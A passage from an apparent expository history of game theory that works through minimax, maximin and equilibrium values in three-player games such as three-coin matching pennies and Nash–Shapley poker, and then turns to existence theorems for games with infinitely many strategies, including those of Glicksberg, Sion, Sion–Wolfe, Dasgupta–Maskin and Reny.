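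Now suppose the opponents go first. Player 2 shows Head with probability y and player 3 with probability z, independently. The coins all match with probability yz if player 1 shows Head and (1 − y)(1 − z) if she shows Tail. She will choose the side less likely to match, so the opponents want to make the smaller of these two probabilities as large as possible. The product of the two probabilities is y(1 − y) · z(1 − z). Both y(1 − y) and z(1 − z) are at most 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16, and the smaller probability is at most 1/4. The opponents reach 1/4 by each tossing a fair coin. Player 1's minimax value is therefore 3/4.

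The opponents do better if they can both see a fair coin that player 1 can't see. If each shows whatever that coin shows, the three coins match half the time whichever side player 1 chooses, and she gets 1/2. She can guarantee 1/2, so they can't push her lower, and her correlated minimax value equals her maximin value. This equality is von Neumann's theorem applied to players 2 and 3 as one player who has the four columns as pure strategies.

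In matching pennies, mixed strategies removed the disadvantage of going first. With three coins, going first still leaves player 1 worse off by a quarter, and it leaves the opponents worse off by the same amount if they have no shared coin. The opponents need to predict each other's choices without player 1 being able to predict them. If they flip separate coins, they can't predict each other either, so they show different sides half the time, and player 1 then wins whatever she does.

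The opponents can gain even from an imperfect signal. Suppose they live in different towns where it rains on half of all days, and the weather is the same in both on 60% of days. If each shows Head when it rains and Tail when it doesn't, they show the same side 60% of the time, and player 1 gets 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7. Gossner and Hörner (2006), in *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to*, prove that the opponents can bring her below 3/4 whenever their signals are not independent and she receives no signal. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, measure in bits how closely the opponents' choices are linked. The choices share 0 bits if each opponent flips a separate fair coin and 1 bit if both use the same coin. Letting the opponents share more bits lowers the payoff to which they can hold player 1, or leaves it unchanged.

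The gap depends only on player 1's payoffs, so it can also occur in games that are not zero-sum. An exercise in the University of British Columbia's *Assignment #3* (2023) gives one player the payoffs of the three-coin game, doubled and then reduced by 2. The other two players' payoffs do not oppose hers. Her maximin value is −1 and her minimax value is −1/2.

### Product distributions are not convex

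A product distribution is a distribution over joint actions that arises when each player randomises independently. If two players toss separate coins that land Head with probabilities y and z, the outcomes Head-Head, Head-Tail, Tail-Head and Tail-Tail have probabilities yz, y(1 − z), (1 − y)z and (1 − y)(1 − z). A distribution over these four outcomes, taken in that order, is a product distribution exactly when the first probability times the fourth equals the second times the third.

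If both opponents always show Head, or both always show Tail, the distribution passes the test because 1 × 0 = 0 × 0. The shared coin is a fifty-fifty mixture of these two distributions, and it fails because 1/2 × 1/2 is not 0 × 0. The product distributions therefore do not form a convex set. The distributions over the four joint actions fill a tetrahedron with one corner for each joint action. The product distributions form a curved surface inside it that passes through all four corners but misses the midpoint between Head-Head and Tail-Tail. Opponents who share a signal can choose any point in the tetrahedron, while independent opponents can choose only points on the surface.

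We could try to avoid the problem by describing the opponents by the pair (y, z), since such pairs form a square, which is convex. But then the payoff causes trouble. If player 1 shows each side half the time, her expected payoff is

1 − ½[yz + (1 − y)(1 − z)]

This is 1/2 at (1, 1), where both opponents show Head, and 1/2 at (0, 0), where both show Tail. At the midpoint (1/2, 1/2) it is 3/4. Von Neumann's condition (K) requires the payoff there to be at most 1/2, so the payoff is not quasi-convex in the opponents' joint choice. Von Neumann's proof needs both a convex set of opponents' choices and a payoff that is quasi-convex on that set. The payoff is linear in the tetrahedron, but the opponents' set there is not convex. Moving to the square makes the set convex, but the payoff is then not quasi-convex.

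Von Neumann's 1928 proof breaks down at the step where the opponents reply to player 1. Against her even mixture, their only best joint replies are the opposite corners (1, 1) and (0, 0) of the square. Her best reply to the first corner is Tail and to the second is Head, so no mixture of hers is a best reply to any of the opponents' best replies to it.

The proof by separation in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* fails for the same reason. Each column of the table gives a point whose coordinates are player 1's payoffs from Head and Tail. The four points are (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). With a shared signal, the opponents can reach every point in the triangle with these corners, including (1/2, 1/2). Without a shared signal, they can't reach a region along the side from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the lowest point with equal coordinates they can reach is (3/4, 3/4).

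Independent opponents can't hold player 1 to 0.6, because no point they can reach has both coordinates at or below 0.6. In a two-player game, a line would separate the reachable points from the points with both coordinates at or below 0.6, and that line would give player 1 a mixed strategy that earns more than 0.6. No such line exists here, because it would have to leave (0, 1) and (1, 0) on the same side, and therefore also their midpoint (1/2, 1/2), which belongs to the other set. So player 1 can't guarantee more than 0.6, even though independent opponents can't hold her to 0.6.

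Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, study three-player games in which player 1 has two pure strategies and her only payoffs are 0 and 1. They show that her minimax value is always 0, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. It is 3/4 only if each pure strategy of either opponent can help produce a 0 against at most one of her strategies, so the opponents have to agree on which one to attack. The three-coin game is an example of this case, the only one in this class where her maximin value is lower than her minimax value.

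### Each opponent minimises alone

Nash's theorem survives because it needs convexity only for one player at a time. If we fix the strategies of players 1 and 3, the probability that all the coins match is

pyz + (1 − p)(1 − y)(1 − z)

This is linear in y with slope p + z − 1. Player 2 wants the coins to match, so he shows Head if p + z is above 1 and Tail if it is below, and any y is a best response if it is exactly 1. His best responses therefore form either a single point or the whole interval from 0 to 1, both of which are convex. Player 3 follows the same rule with p + y. Player 1 wants the coins not to match, so she shows Tail if y + z is above 1 and Head if it is below.

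These rules are enough to find every equilibrium. If y + z is above 1, player 1 shows Tail, so p = 0 and player 2 compares z with 1. If z were below 1, player 2 would also show Tail, so y would be 0 and y + z would be below 1, a contradiction. So z = 1, and the same argument for player 3 gives y = 1. If y + z is below 1, the same reasoning with Head and Tail exchanged gives p = 1 and y = z = 0.

The remaining case is y + z = 1. If player 2 always showed Head and player 3 always showed Tail, player 2's rule would require p = 1 and player 3's would require p = 0. The reverse arrangement fails in the same way. Both opponents must therefore mix, which they do only if p + z = 1 and p + y = 1, so all three probabilities are 1/2. The game has exactly three equilibria:

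| Equilibrium | Player 1's payoff | Payoff to each of players 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All three show each side half the time | 3/4 | −3/8 |
| Player 1 shows Tail, players 2 and 3 show Head | 1 | −1/2 |
| Player 1 shows Head, players 2 and 3 show Tail | 1 | −1/2 |

As in the drivers' game with the fictitious player, the equilibria of this three-player zero-sum game have different payoffs and are not interchangeable. If player 1 plays her part in the second equilibrium and her opponents play theirs in the third, all three show Tail and she gets nothing.

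The second equilibrium looks strange because players 2 and 3 are losing as much as the rules allow and could stop losing by both switching to Tail. But if only one of them switches, the coins still don't match, so neither has a reason to switch alone. Equilibria of this kind are easy to miss. Gossner and Hörner present the game as a story in which two lovers want to meet alone at a bridge or a cottage, and a chaperone tries to be wherever they meet. They describe the equilibrium in which all three mix evenly as the only one, and there the lovers meet alone a quarter of the time. But it is also an equilibrium for all three to always go to the bridge, or always to the cottage, and then the lovers never meet alone.

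We can now see exactly where the derivation of the minimax theorem from an equilibrium breaks down. With two players, the column player's equilibrium strategy minimises the row player's payoff, given her strategy. With three players, the equilibrium conditions for players 2 and 3 say only that

u₁(s₁\*, s₂\*, s₃\*) = min over s₂ of u₁(s₁\*, s₂, s₃\*)

u₁(s₁\*, s₂\*, s₃\*) = min over s₃ of u₁(s₁\*, s₂\*, s₃)

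The derivation needs the minimum over s₂ and s₃ together, which may be lower than the minimum over either one alone. At the equilibrium where everyone mixes evenly, player 1 gets 3/4. She still gets 3/4 if only player 2 or only player 3 switches to Head, but she gets 1/2 if both do. Starting from this equilibrium, her payoff as a function of y and z stays constant when only one of them changes but falls along one diagonal, so neither opponent can lower it alone.

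The two opponents have the same payoffs, so they agree on which joint strategy is better. They fail to minimise player 1's payoff because each controls only his own coin.

### The order of the three numbers

An equilibrium payoff can be above the minimax value, and the minimax value can be above the maximin value, but neither can happen the other way round. For every player in every finite game,

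equilibrium payoff ≥ minimax value ≥ correlated minimax value = maximin value

The proof for player 1 takes three steps.

1. We have already seen that her equilibrium payoff is at least her minimax value, because her strategy is a best response to opponents who randomise independently.
2. Opponents who share a random signal can do everything that independent opponents can do, and more. Minimising over a larger set can't give a higher result, so the correlated minimax value is at most the minimax value.
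3. Opponents who share a signal act like a single player whose pure strategies are their joint actions. Von Neumann's theorem then makes the correlated minimax value equal to the maximin value.

A single opponent has nobody to coordinate with, so the last three numbers are equal. If the game is also zero-sum, the two players' minimax values add up to zero, as their payoffs do, so each player's equilibrium payoff also equals their minimax value.

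With three coins, the minimax values add up to −1/4 rather than zero. Player 1's is 3/4. Player 2's is −1/2, because players 1 and 3 can always make him pay by showing different sides, and player 3's is −1/2 for the same reason. So at every equilibrium, the players together get 1/4 more than the sum of their minimax values. At the equilibrium where everyone mixes evenly, players 2 and 3 each get 1/8 of this surplus. At the other two equilibria, player 1 gets all of it.

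Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*, show that each inequality can be strict or not, in any combination. Two of their games use the same coins with different payments, and the rules treat all three players alike. In "odd man out", a player whose coin differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. In "odd man in", the two players whose coins match each pay 1 to the third. If all three coins match, nobody pays in either game. Another game follows the rules of odd man in but lets players choose rock, paper or scissors, with no payments if all three choices are the same or all three differ. Player 1's numbers are:

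| Game | Maximin value | Minimax value | Equilibrium payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd man out | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd man in | −1 | −1 | anything from −1 to 2 |
| Odd man in with rock, paper, scissors | −2/3 | −1/2 | 0 if all three mix evenly |

In odd man out, opponents who share a coin can make player 1 the odd one out half the time, so she loses 1 on average. Opponents who independently show Head with probabilities y and z can't push her average payoff below 0. If y + z is at most 1, she shows Tail and gets y + z − 4yz on average. Since 4yz is never more than (y + z)², this is at least (y + z)(1 − y − z), which is not negative. If y + z is above 1, she shows Head and the same argument applies. By symmetry, every player has a minimax value of 0. Equilibrium payoffs can't be below 0 and must add up to 0, so every equilibrium gives every player 0.

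This game therefore has a value in the sense of Nash's 1951 paper, but no equilibrium strategy guarantees it. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, study the same game with the payments halved. All three players showing Head is an equilibrium, and so is all three showing Tail. A player who follows the first equilibrium while her opponents follow the second is the odd one out every time. Ge and colleagues are interested in programs that play mahjong and poker against several opponents, where an equilibrium strategy does not ensure that a program breaks even.

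In odd man in, a player's equilibrium payoff can vary widely. Suppose player 1 always shows Head and player 2 always shows Tail. Player 3 then matches one of them and pays 1 whatever he does, so every strategy is a best response for him. If he shows Head with probability r, player 1 gets 2 − 3r and player 2 gets 3r − 1, and neither of them can gain by switching. This is an equilibrium for every r between 0 and 1, so player 3 can decide which of the others wins. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who is indifferent between two strategies can't change his opponent's payoff by choosing between them, because it is always the negative of his own. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a family of equilibria in a small poker game where one player can likewise transfer winnings from a second player to a third.

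In the rock, paper, scissors version all three numbers differ. Opponents who share a signal can always choose two different options at random, so player 1 matches one of them two thirds of the time and loses 2/3 on average. Independent opponents do best when one always chooses rock and the other chooses paper and scissors equally often. Player 1 then loses 1 if she chooses rock and 1/2 on average if she chooses paper or scissors.

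When opponents randomise independently, player 1's minimax value can be irrational even if all payoffs are rational, which cannot happen in a two-player game. Hansen and colleagues give a three-player example in which player 1's payoffs are all 0 or 1, and it can be described with coins. Players 2 and 3 each show Head or Tail, and player 1 bets on one of three statements: both coins show Head, player 2's coin shows Tail, or player 3's coin shows Tail. She gets 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If each opponent shows Head with probability y, the expected payoffs of the bets are y², 1 − y and 1 − y. The opponents do best by making these equal, which requires y² + y = 1, so y = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. Player 1's minimax value is then 1 − y = (3 − √5)/2, about 0.382. With a shared signal, the opponents could choose Head-Head, Head-Tail and Tail-Head with probability 1/3 each and hold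 her to 1/3, which is also what she can guarantee by making each bet with probability 1/3.

### A three-man poker game

We have already met one irrational equilibrium, in the three-man poker game of Nash's 1951 paper. Each player puts two chips into the pot and receives one card, which is equally likely to be high or low. The players take turns to bet two chips or pass. Once someone bets, the other two may each call with two chips or drop out. The highest hand among those who bet or called wins the pot, and tied winners split it. If nobody bets, the players take their chips back.

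Nash described the players' strategies by the probability of each action in each situation. He ruled out actions that are always worse than an alternative, and then showed that most of the remaining probabilities had to be zero because any other value led to a contradiction. Players never drop out with a high card and never call with a low one. Four probabilities remain, and each must lie strictly between 0 and 1. The player must therefore be indifferent between the two actions in question, which gives a system of algebraic equations with only one solution in the permitted range:

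- player 1 opens the betting with a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308, and otherwise passes and waits to call;
- player 2, if player 1 has passed, bets with a high card with probability 0.826;
- player 2, in the same situation, bluffs with a low card with probability 0.044;
- player 3, if both others have passed, always bets with a high card and bluffs with a low card with probability 0.635.

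The average payoffs are −0.147 chips for player 1, −0.096 for player 2 and 0.243 for player 3. Since the game has a single equilibrium, these are also the players' values in Nash's sense.

Nash analysed the game further with Lloyd Shapley, a fellow student at Princeton. Nash and Shapley, in *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, attributed player 3's advantage to his position. If the first two players pass, he can end the hand at no cost by passing too, or he can bluff. They then asked what each player could secure if the other two played as a team. The comparison below uses the same stakes as in Nash's paper, two chips to enter and two to bet:

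| | Equilibrium payoff | Payoff the player can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −0.147 | −0.167 |
| Player 2 | −0.096 | −0.114 |
| Player 3 | 0.243 | 0.031 |

Player 3 can make a small profit even against an alliance of the other two, but he would lose most of his equilibrium winnings. Nash and Shapley concluded that he has by far the most to fear from collusion. Players 1 and 2 each lose about 0.02 chips if the other two players combine against them.

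Players 1 and 2 can hold player 3 to 0.031 without a shared signal, and players 2 and 3 can do the same to player 1. But to hold player 2 to −0.114, players 1 and 3 have to draw one of two joint plans, with probabilities 8/11 and 3/11, and both follow it. This is their only optimal strategy, so they can't achieve the same result by randomising separately. Player 2's minimax value is therefore above his maximin value, while the two values are equal for each of the other players.

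Nash and Shapley also vary the entry stake, or ante, relative to the bet. If the ante is no larger than the bet, there is only one equilibrium. If it is more than four times the bet, any player can guarantee 0 by betting on every hand. By the chain of inequalities, every player then gets at least 0 at an equilibrium, and since the payoffs add up to zero, everybody gets exactly 0.

If the ante is about 1.04 times the bet, player 2 has a range of equilibrium strategies that all give him the same payoff. As he moves along this range, player 1's payoff falls from −0.0755 to −0.0826 of the ante, and player 3's rises from 0.1230 to 0.1301. The equilibria are interchangeable, but the game has no value for players 1 and 3. With a slightly larger ante, up to about 1.13 times the bet, there are many equilibria. They are not interchangeable, but each player's payoff is the same in all of them, at least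 if Nash and Shapley found them all. A two-player zero-sum game always has both a value and interchangeable equilibria, but three-person poker can have either property without the other.

### What a coalition can guarantee and what others cannot prevent

In their poker analysis, Nash and Shapley followed von Neumann and Morgenstern in measuring a coalition's strength by the total payoff it can secure. That total is meaningful only if the members can make payments to one another. Robert Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, considered coalitions whose members can agree on a joint strategy but can't transfer payoffs. Their strength is then a set of lists of payoffs, with one payoff for each member. He distinguished two ways in which a coalition may be able to obtain such a list:

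- The coalition is α-effective for the list if it has a joint strategy that gives every member at least the listed payoff, whatever the other players do.
- It is β-effective for the list if, for every joint strategy of the other players, it has a reply that gives every member at least the listed payoff.

In other words, α-effectiveness describes what a coalition can guarantee, and β-effectiveness describes what the others can't prevent it from getting. Aumann and Bezalel Peleg had formulated the two notions in a 1960 paper, according to the bibliography *Bezalel Peleg*. A coalition that can guarantee a list of payoffs can't be prevented from getting it, but the converse may fail. Aumann gave an example in which players 1 and 2 jointly choose A or B and player 3 chooses L or R. The entries are the payoffs to players 1 and 2:

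| | Player 3 chooses L | Player 3 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 choose A | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Players 1 and 2 choose B | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

Suppose the coalition chooses A with probability r and player 3 chooses L with probability q. On average, player 1 gets r + q − 1 and player 2 gets 1 − r − q. Both get at least 0 only if r = 1 − q. If the coalition knows q, it can choose this r, so player 3 can't prevent it from getting (0, 0). But no single r works for every q, so the coalition can't guarantee (0, 0).

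Unlike the gap in the three-coin game, this one arises because the coalition has to satisfy two members with different payoffs, and the minimax theorem applies to a single number. It doesn't depend on whether the players outside the coalition can coordinate, since Aumann allowed them to use a shared signal and his example has only one such player anyway. If players 1 and 2 could pay each other, only their total payoff would matter, and in this example it is 0 at every outcome.

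For the same reason, the two notions coincide for a coalition of one. With three coins, player 1 can guarantee 1/2, and opponents who share a signal can prevent her from getting more, so both notions give 1/2. The value is 3/4 only if her opponents must randomise separately. The notions also coincide for the coalition of players 2 and 3, because its members always receive equal payoffs. Acting together, they can limit their average loss to 1/4 each, and player 1 can prevent them from doing better.

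Aumann thought that β-effectiveness, although less intuitive, might prove to be the more important notion because of its role in infinitely repeated games. The payoffs that no coalition can improve on, in the β sense, are exactly the long-run average payoffs of the repeated game's equilibria in which no group of players can gain by deviating together.

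## 1952–1999: games with infinitely many strategies

Many ordinary decisions do not fit into a finite game. A shop can charge any price, and a general can divide an army between two fronts in any proportion. When players have infinitely many pure strategies, a zero-sum game may have no value and other games may have no equilibrium. In the 1950s mathematicians found conditions that guarantee a value or an equilibrium in such games, along with simple examples of how these guarantees can fail without those conditions.

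### Compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs

In a finite game every player has a best response, and the mixed strategies form a closed and bounded set. For games with infinitely many strategies, theorems usually replace finiteness with the assumptions that each player's set of pure strategies is compact and that payoffs are continuous. A set of numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded. The positive integers are not compact because they have no upper bound. In more general spaces, a set is compact if any collection of open sets that covers it contains finitely many that still cover it. Payoffs are continuous if small changes in the players' choices change the payoffs only slightly.

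Glicksberg (1952) extended Nash's result in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proving that an n-player game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if each player has a compact set of pure strategies and all payoffs are continuous. In such games, a mixed strategy may spread its probability over a whole interval. Glicksberg defined a sequence of mixed strategies as converging to f if, for every continuous function, the function's average under the sequence converges to its average under f. For example, the strategies that choose 1/2 − 1/n for certain converge to the strategy that chooses 1/2 for certain. Under this definition, the set of mixed strategies is compact and expected payoffs are continuous.

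Nash's best-response argument then works if Kakutani's fixed-point theorem holds in infinite-dimensional spaces. Glicksberg extended the theorem by covering the compact set with finitely many small neighbourhoods. The weighted averages of their centres form a finite-dimensional set. Kakutani's original theorem applies to this set once each Φ(x) is enlarged slightly so that it meets the set, and it gives a point x very close to its own Φ(x). As the neighbourhoods shrink, these points accumulate at a fixed point.

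Ky Fan published the same extension of Kakutani's theorem in 1952. According to Simons, in *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs*, Fan used it to generalize von Neumann's 1937 minimax theorem to infinite-dimensional sets. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a third result that year, in which the actions available to each person depend on what the others choose. For example, what a shopper can buy depends on the prices that sellers set. In equilibrium, everyone chooses an available action and nobody prefers another available one. In its common modern form, Debreu's theorem requires the available actions to form compact convex sets that vary continuously with the others' choices. Debreu and Kenneth Arrow used the theorem to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium.

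### Sion's minimax theorem

The minimax theorem needs weaker conditions. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, considered a function f(x, y) on two convex sets X and Y, at least one of them compact, for which

- for every y and every number c, the points x with f(x, y) ≥ c form a closed convex set;
- for every x and every number c, the points y with f(x, y) ≤ c form a closed convex set.

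Then sup inf f = inf sup f. The convexity is von Neumann's condition (K). The closedness, called semicontinuity, allows f to jump up at a point but not down as x varies, and down but not up as y varies.

Sion argued by contradiction. He could not use a fixed-point theorem, because f need not be continuous, or separate two convex sets by a plane, because f need not be linear or even concave in x. He supposed that some number c lay strictly between sup inf f and inf sup f. Each x then has a reply y that makes f smaller than c, and each y has a reply x that makes it larger. By compactness, finitely many replies are enough. Sion discarded replies until all the remaining ones were needed, then used a theorem about sets that cover a simplex to find a point x₀ with f(x₀, y) < c for every remaining y, and a point y₀ with f(x, y₀) > c for every remaining x. Since x₀ and y₀ are weighted averages of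 the remaining replies, and f is quasi-concave in x and quasi-convex in y, f(x₀, y₀) would have to be both above c and below it.

Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, sets this theorem beside the general form of the results of Nash, Glicksberg and Fan:

| | Equilibrium | Minimax equality |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Any finite number | Two, zero-sum |
| Strategy sets | All convex and compact | Both convex, at least one compact |
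| Payoffs | Continuous in all choices together | Semicontinuous in each player's choice separately |
| Shape of payoffs | Quasi-concave in the player's own choice | Quasi-concave in x, quasi-convex in y |

Mixed strategies always satisfy the last row, because expected payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities. Sorin identifies joint continuity as the main difference. The proofs also differ. Simons reports that mathematicians long believed that Sion's theorem required Brouwer's theorem or a closely related result, until Alain Ghouila-Houri derived Sion's theorem in 1966 from a simple combinatorial property of convex sets. Equilibrium is more closely tied to fixed points. Sorin notes that Andrew McLennan and Rabee Tourky derived Kakutani's theorem in 2006 from the existence of equilibria in finite two-player games.

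Sion gave an example to show that semicontinuity matters. The maximising player chooses x and the minimising player chooses y, both between 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 if x < 1/2 and y = 0, or if x ≥ 1/2 and y = 1. Otherwise it is 1. For every x, the minimising player can make the payoff 0 by choosing y = 0 or y = 1, so sup inf is 0. For every y, some x gives a payoff of 1, so inf sup is 1. When y = 1, the payoff jumps down from 1 to 0 as x reaches 1/2. If it were still 1 at x = 1/2, that choice would guarantee a payoff of 1, and sup inf and inf sup would both be 1. The gap also disappears if the players can randomise. By choosing 0 and 1 with equal probability, the maximising player secures an expected payoff of at least 1/2, and the minimising player can hold it to 1/2.

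### Naming the larger number

Some games have no value even in mixed strategies. Suppose that two players each name a positive integer and the larger number wins, with ties going to player 1. Any mixed strategy for player 1 gives very large numbers very little total probability. If she names n with probability 1/2ⁿ, for example, player 2 can name 11 and lose only when she names 11 or more, which happens with probability 1/1024. If he knows her strategy, he can make her chance of winning as small as he likes by naming a large enough number, so the chance she can guarantee is 0. If player 2 has to reveal his mixed strategy first, she can do the same to him, so he cannot place any limit below 1 on her chance of winning.

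The gap of 1 is the largest possible between two probabilities. The payoffs jump by at most 1 and every pure strategy is simple, so the gap arises because the list of strategies has no last element. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, points out that player 1 would need ∞ as an extra strategy. With it she would always win, and the game would have the value 1.

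Even with compact strategy sets, a game can have no value if its payoffs jump at certain points. In 1938 Ville described such a game, in which two players choose numbers from 0 to 1 and try to outbid each other, but the highest bid, 1, is a bad choice. Each player wants to come as close to 1 as possible without reaching it.

### The Sion–Wolfe game

In 1957 Sion and Philip Wolfe published a less extreme example. The maximising player chooses x and the minimising player chooses y, both between 0 and 1. The maximising player loses 1 if y is above x by less than 1/2, gets 0 if y equals x or is above it by exactly 1/2, and gains 1 otherwise.

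We can interpret this game as a battle on two fronts. Each player has one unit of troops and sends part of it, x or y, to the first front and the rest to the second. The minimising player already has another half unit on the second front. The larger force on each front wins there. The maximising player can never win both fronts, and gets 1 for winning one, −1 for losing both, and 0 for a draw on one and a loss on the other.

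Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, restate the original result that sup inf is 1/3 and inf sup is 3/7. The maximising player can guarantee an average payoff of at least 1/3 by choosing x = 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each. The minimising player can hold that average to at most 3/7, whatever her strategy, by choosing y = 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

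To see why she can't guarantee more than 1/3, let a be the probability that her strategy gives to numbers below 1/2. The minimising player has two good replies. He can choose y just below 1/2, close enough that she has almost no chance of choosing a number that is at least y but below 1/2. He wins when her x is below 1/2 and loses otherwise, so she averages about 1 − 2a. Or he can choose y = 1, against which only numbers below 1/2 earn her 1, so she averages at most a. Since 1 − 2a and a cannot both be above 1/3, one of these replies holds her average to 1/3, or as close to it as he likes.

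The other number comes from letting the minimising player go first. His strategy gives some probability to the numbers below 1/2, some to 1/2 itself, some to the numbers between 1/2 and 1, and some to 1. Call these probabilities m₁, m₂, m₃ and m₄. The maximising player considers three replies, with approximate payoffs:

| Her reply | Payoff |
|---|---|
| x = 0 | at least −m₁ + m₃ + m₄ |
| x just below 1/2 | m₁ − m₂ − m₃ + m₄ |
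| x = 1 | m₁ + m₂ + m₃ |

If we average the three rows with weights 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7, the coefficients of m₁, m₂ and m₄ become 3/7 and that of m₃ becomes 5/7. The m's add up to 1, so the average is at least 3/7, and at least one reply must give at least 3/7.

In both arguments, the player who replies can choose a number below 1/2 but closer to it than the other player is likely to choose. When both players choose numbers just below 1/2, the player with the larger number wins, so the Sion–Wolfe game contains the game of naming the larger number. The gap is only 2/21 because the players also have other good choices.

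Limiting both players to multiples of 1/n makes the game finite, so it has a value. Aspect and Ewerhart found that this value is 2/5, between 1/3 and 3/7, for every even n from 4 onwards. The maximising player's only optimal strategy chooses 0 and the last grid point below 1/2 with probability 1/5 each, and 1 with probability 3/5. As the grid becomes finer, this strategy converges to one that chooses 0, 1/2 and 1 with the same probabilities. The limiting strategy guarantees only 1/5, because y = 1 gives a payoff of 0 against both 1/2 and 1. If the payoffs were continuous, the guarantee would carry over to the limit, as Glicksberg's proof requires.

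When n is odd, y = x + 1/2 never occurs on the grid, and the original payoff rule gives a value of 3/7. If we restore the draws along a neighbouring line of grid points, the value is 1/3 when the line favours the minimising player. When it favours the maximising player, the value is 1/2, which is outside the range from 1/3 to 3/7. The infinite game behaves similarly if we replace 1/2 in the payoff rule by another number α. The value is 1/3 for every α between 1/2 and 1, and 1/2 for every α between 1/3 and 1/2. The infinite game lacks a value only at α = 1/2.

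Another repair is to allow strategies that put probability "just below 1/2" without putting it on any particular number. Such strategies are only finitely additive, meaning that the probabilities of infinitely many separate intervals need not add up to the probability of their union. But if both players use them, the expected payoff can depend on whose choice we average over first, so it is unclear who wins.

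### Equilibrium without a value

A two-player zero-sum game without a value cannot have an equilibrium. A pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by switching. If the maximising player's payoff at an ε-equilibrium is u, she can't get more than u + ε against her opponent's strategy, so inf sup is at most u + ε. He can't hold her below u − ε when she plays hers, so sup inf is at least u − ε. The two therefore differ by at most 2ε. In the Sion–Wolfe game they differ by 2/21, so it has no ε-equilibrium with ε below 1/21.

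In two-player zero-sum games with infinitely many strategies, as in finite ones, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal strategies. Such a game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when it has a value and each player has a strategy that guarantees it. Stef Tijs proved in 1977 that the game has a value exactly when it has an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, for every ε above 0.

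A game with infinitely many strategies can have a value but no equilibrium. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021) describe an example in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*. Alice picks a positive integer, and Bob wins if he guesses it. If Alice picks uniformly at random from the first N integers, she wins with probability at least 1 − 1/N, so the value of the game to her is 1. But any strategy she uses must give some integer a positive probability, and Bob can guess that integer, so no strategy guarantees her a win.

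A zero-sum game with two players therefore has no equilibrium when the minimax equality fails, but one with three players can still have an equilibrium, as the three-coin game does.

### Jumps in economic games

Payoffs in economics often jump. A shop that charges slightly more than its rival may lose most of its customers, and a bidder who offers slightly less loses the auction. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin gave conditions in 1986 under which games of this kind still have an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Each player chooses from a closed interval, payoffs are bounded, and they jump only where players' choices are related in particular ways, such as being equal. Two further conditions limit the jumps:

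- The sum of all the payoffs may jump up at a point but not down.
- Where a player's payoff jumps, some weighted average of what she would get by choosing slightly less and slightly more is at least what she gets at that point. The weights may not depend on the others' choices, and at an end of the interval only one side counts.

Suppose two shops can each serve two customers at no cost, and three customers will each pay up to 1. The cheaper shop serves two customers and the other serves one. If the prices are equal, each shop serves 1.5 on average. This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. At equal positive prices, either shop would gain by undercutting the other slightly. At unequal prices, the cheaper shop could charge a little more without losing a customer. If both charge 0, either could charge 1 and still serve one customer.

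Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions hold in this game. The shops' total revenue is twice the lower price plus the higher price, which changes continuously with the two prices. At a tie, a shop that lowers its price slightly serves two customers instead of 1.5. The theorem therefore guarantees an equilibrium. In equilibrium, each shop draws its price at random between 1/2 and 1, with probability 2 − 1/p of charging p or less. A shop that charges any price p in this range serves 1/p customers on average, so it earns 1 on average. A price below 1/2 brings in less than 1, even with two customers.

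A shop that always charges 1 is sure to earn 1, but a shop that draws its price from the equilibrium distribution can earn less on average. If the rival always charges 1/2, the shop using the equilibrium distribution serves only one customer and earns about 0.69 on average.

The Sion–Wolfe game satisfies the first condition, since its payoffs always sum to zero, but violates the second. When y = 1/2, the maximising player draws with x = 0 but loses with any slightly larger x. The player can't choose an x below 0 instead, because 0 is the lower end of the interval.

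In 1999, Philip Reny proposed a more general condition called better-reply security. Suppose a sequence of strategy profiles converges to a profile s that is not an equilibrium, and the players' payoffs along the sequence converge to a list u. Better-reply security requires that some player have a strategy that earns more than her payoff in u by a fixed margin, even if the others move slightly away from s. Reny proved that a game with this property has an equilibrium if the strategy sets are compact and convex and each payoff is bounded and quasi-concave in the player's own choice. The theorem also gives an equilibrium in mixed strategies if the game is better-reply secure when players can use mixed strategies.

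Two conditions together guarantee better-reply security. The sum of the payoffs must never jump down, and every player must be able to nearly keep her current payoff, by changing strategy if necessary, when the others' choices shift a little. The shops can nearly keep theirs by undercutting slightly. In a two-player zero-sum game the sum is always 0, so the first condition holds. Sion's semicontinuity condition ensures the second, because it prevents a small change in the opponent's choice from suddenly lowering a player's payoff. When both strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are bounded, Reny's theorem therefore implies Sion's.

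### The only obstruction in win-lose games

The theorems so far rely on notions of closeness between strategies. While working on a problem about learning to make predictions, Hanneke and colleagues found a condition that depends only on the pattern of wins and losses. It applies to two-player games in which every payoff is 0 or 1 and the sets of pure strategies are arbitrary. Such a game can be written as a table, possibly infinite, with a row for each strategy of one player and a column for each strategy of the other. Its VC dimension is the largest n for which some n columns show all 2ⁿ patterns of 0s and 1s across the rows.

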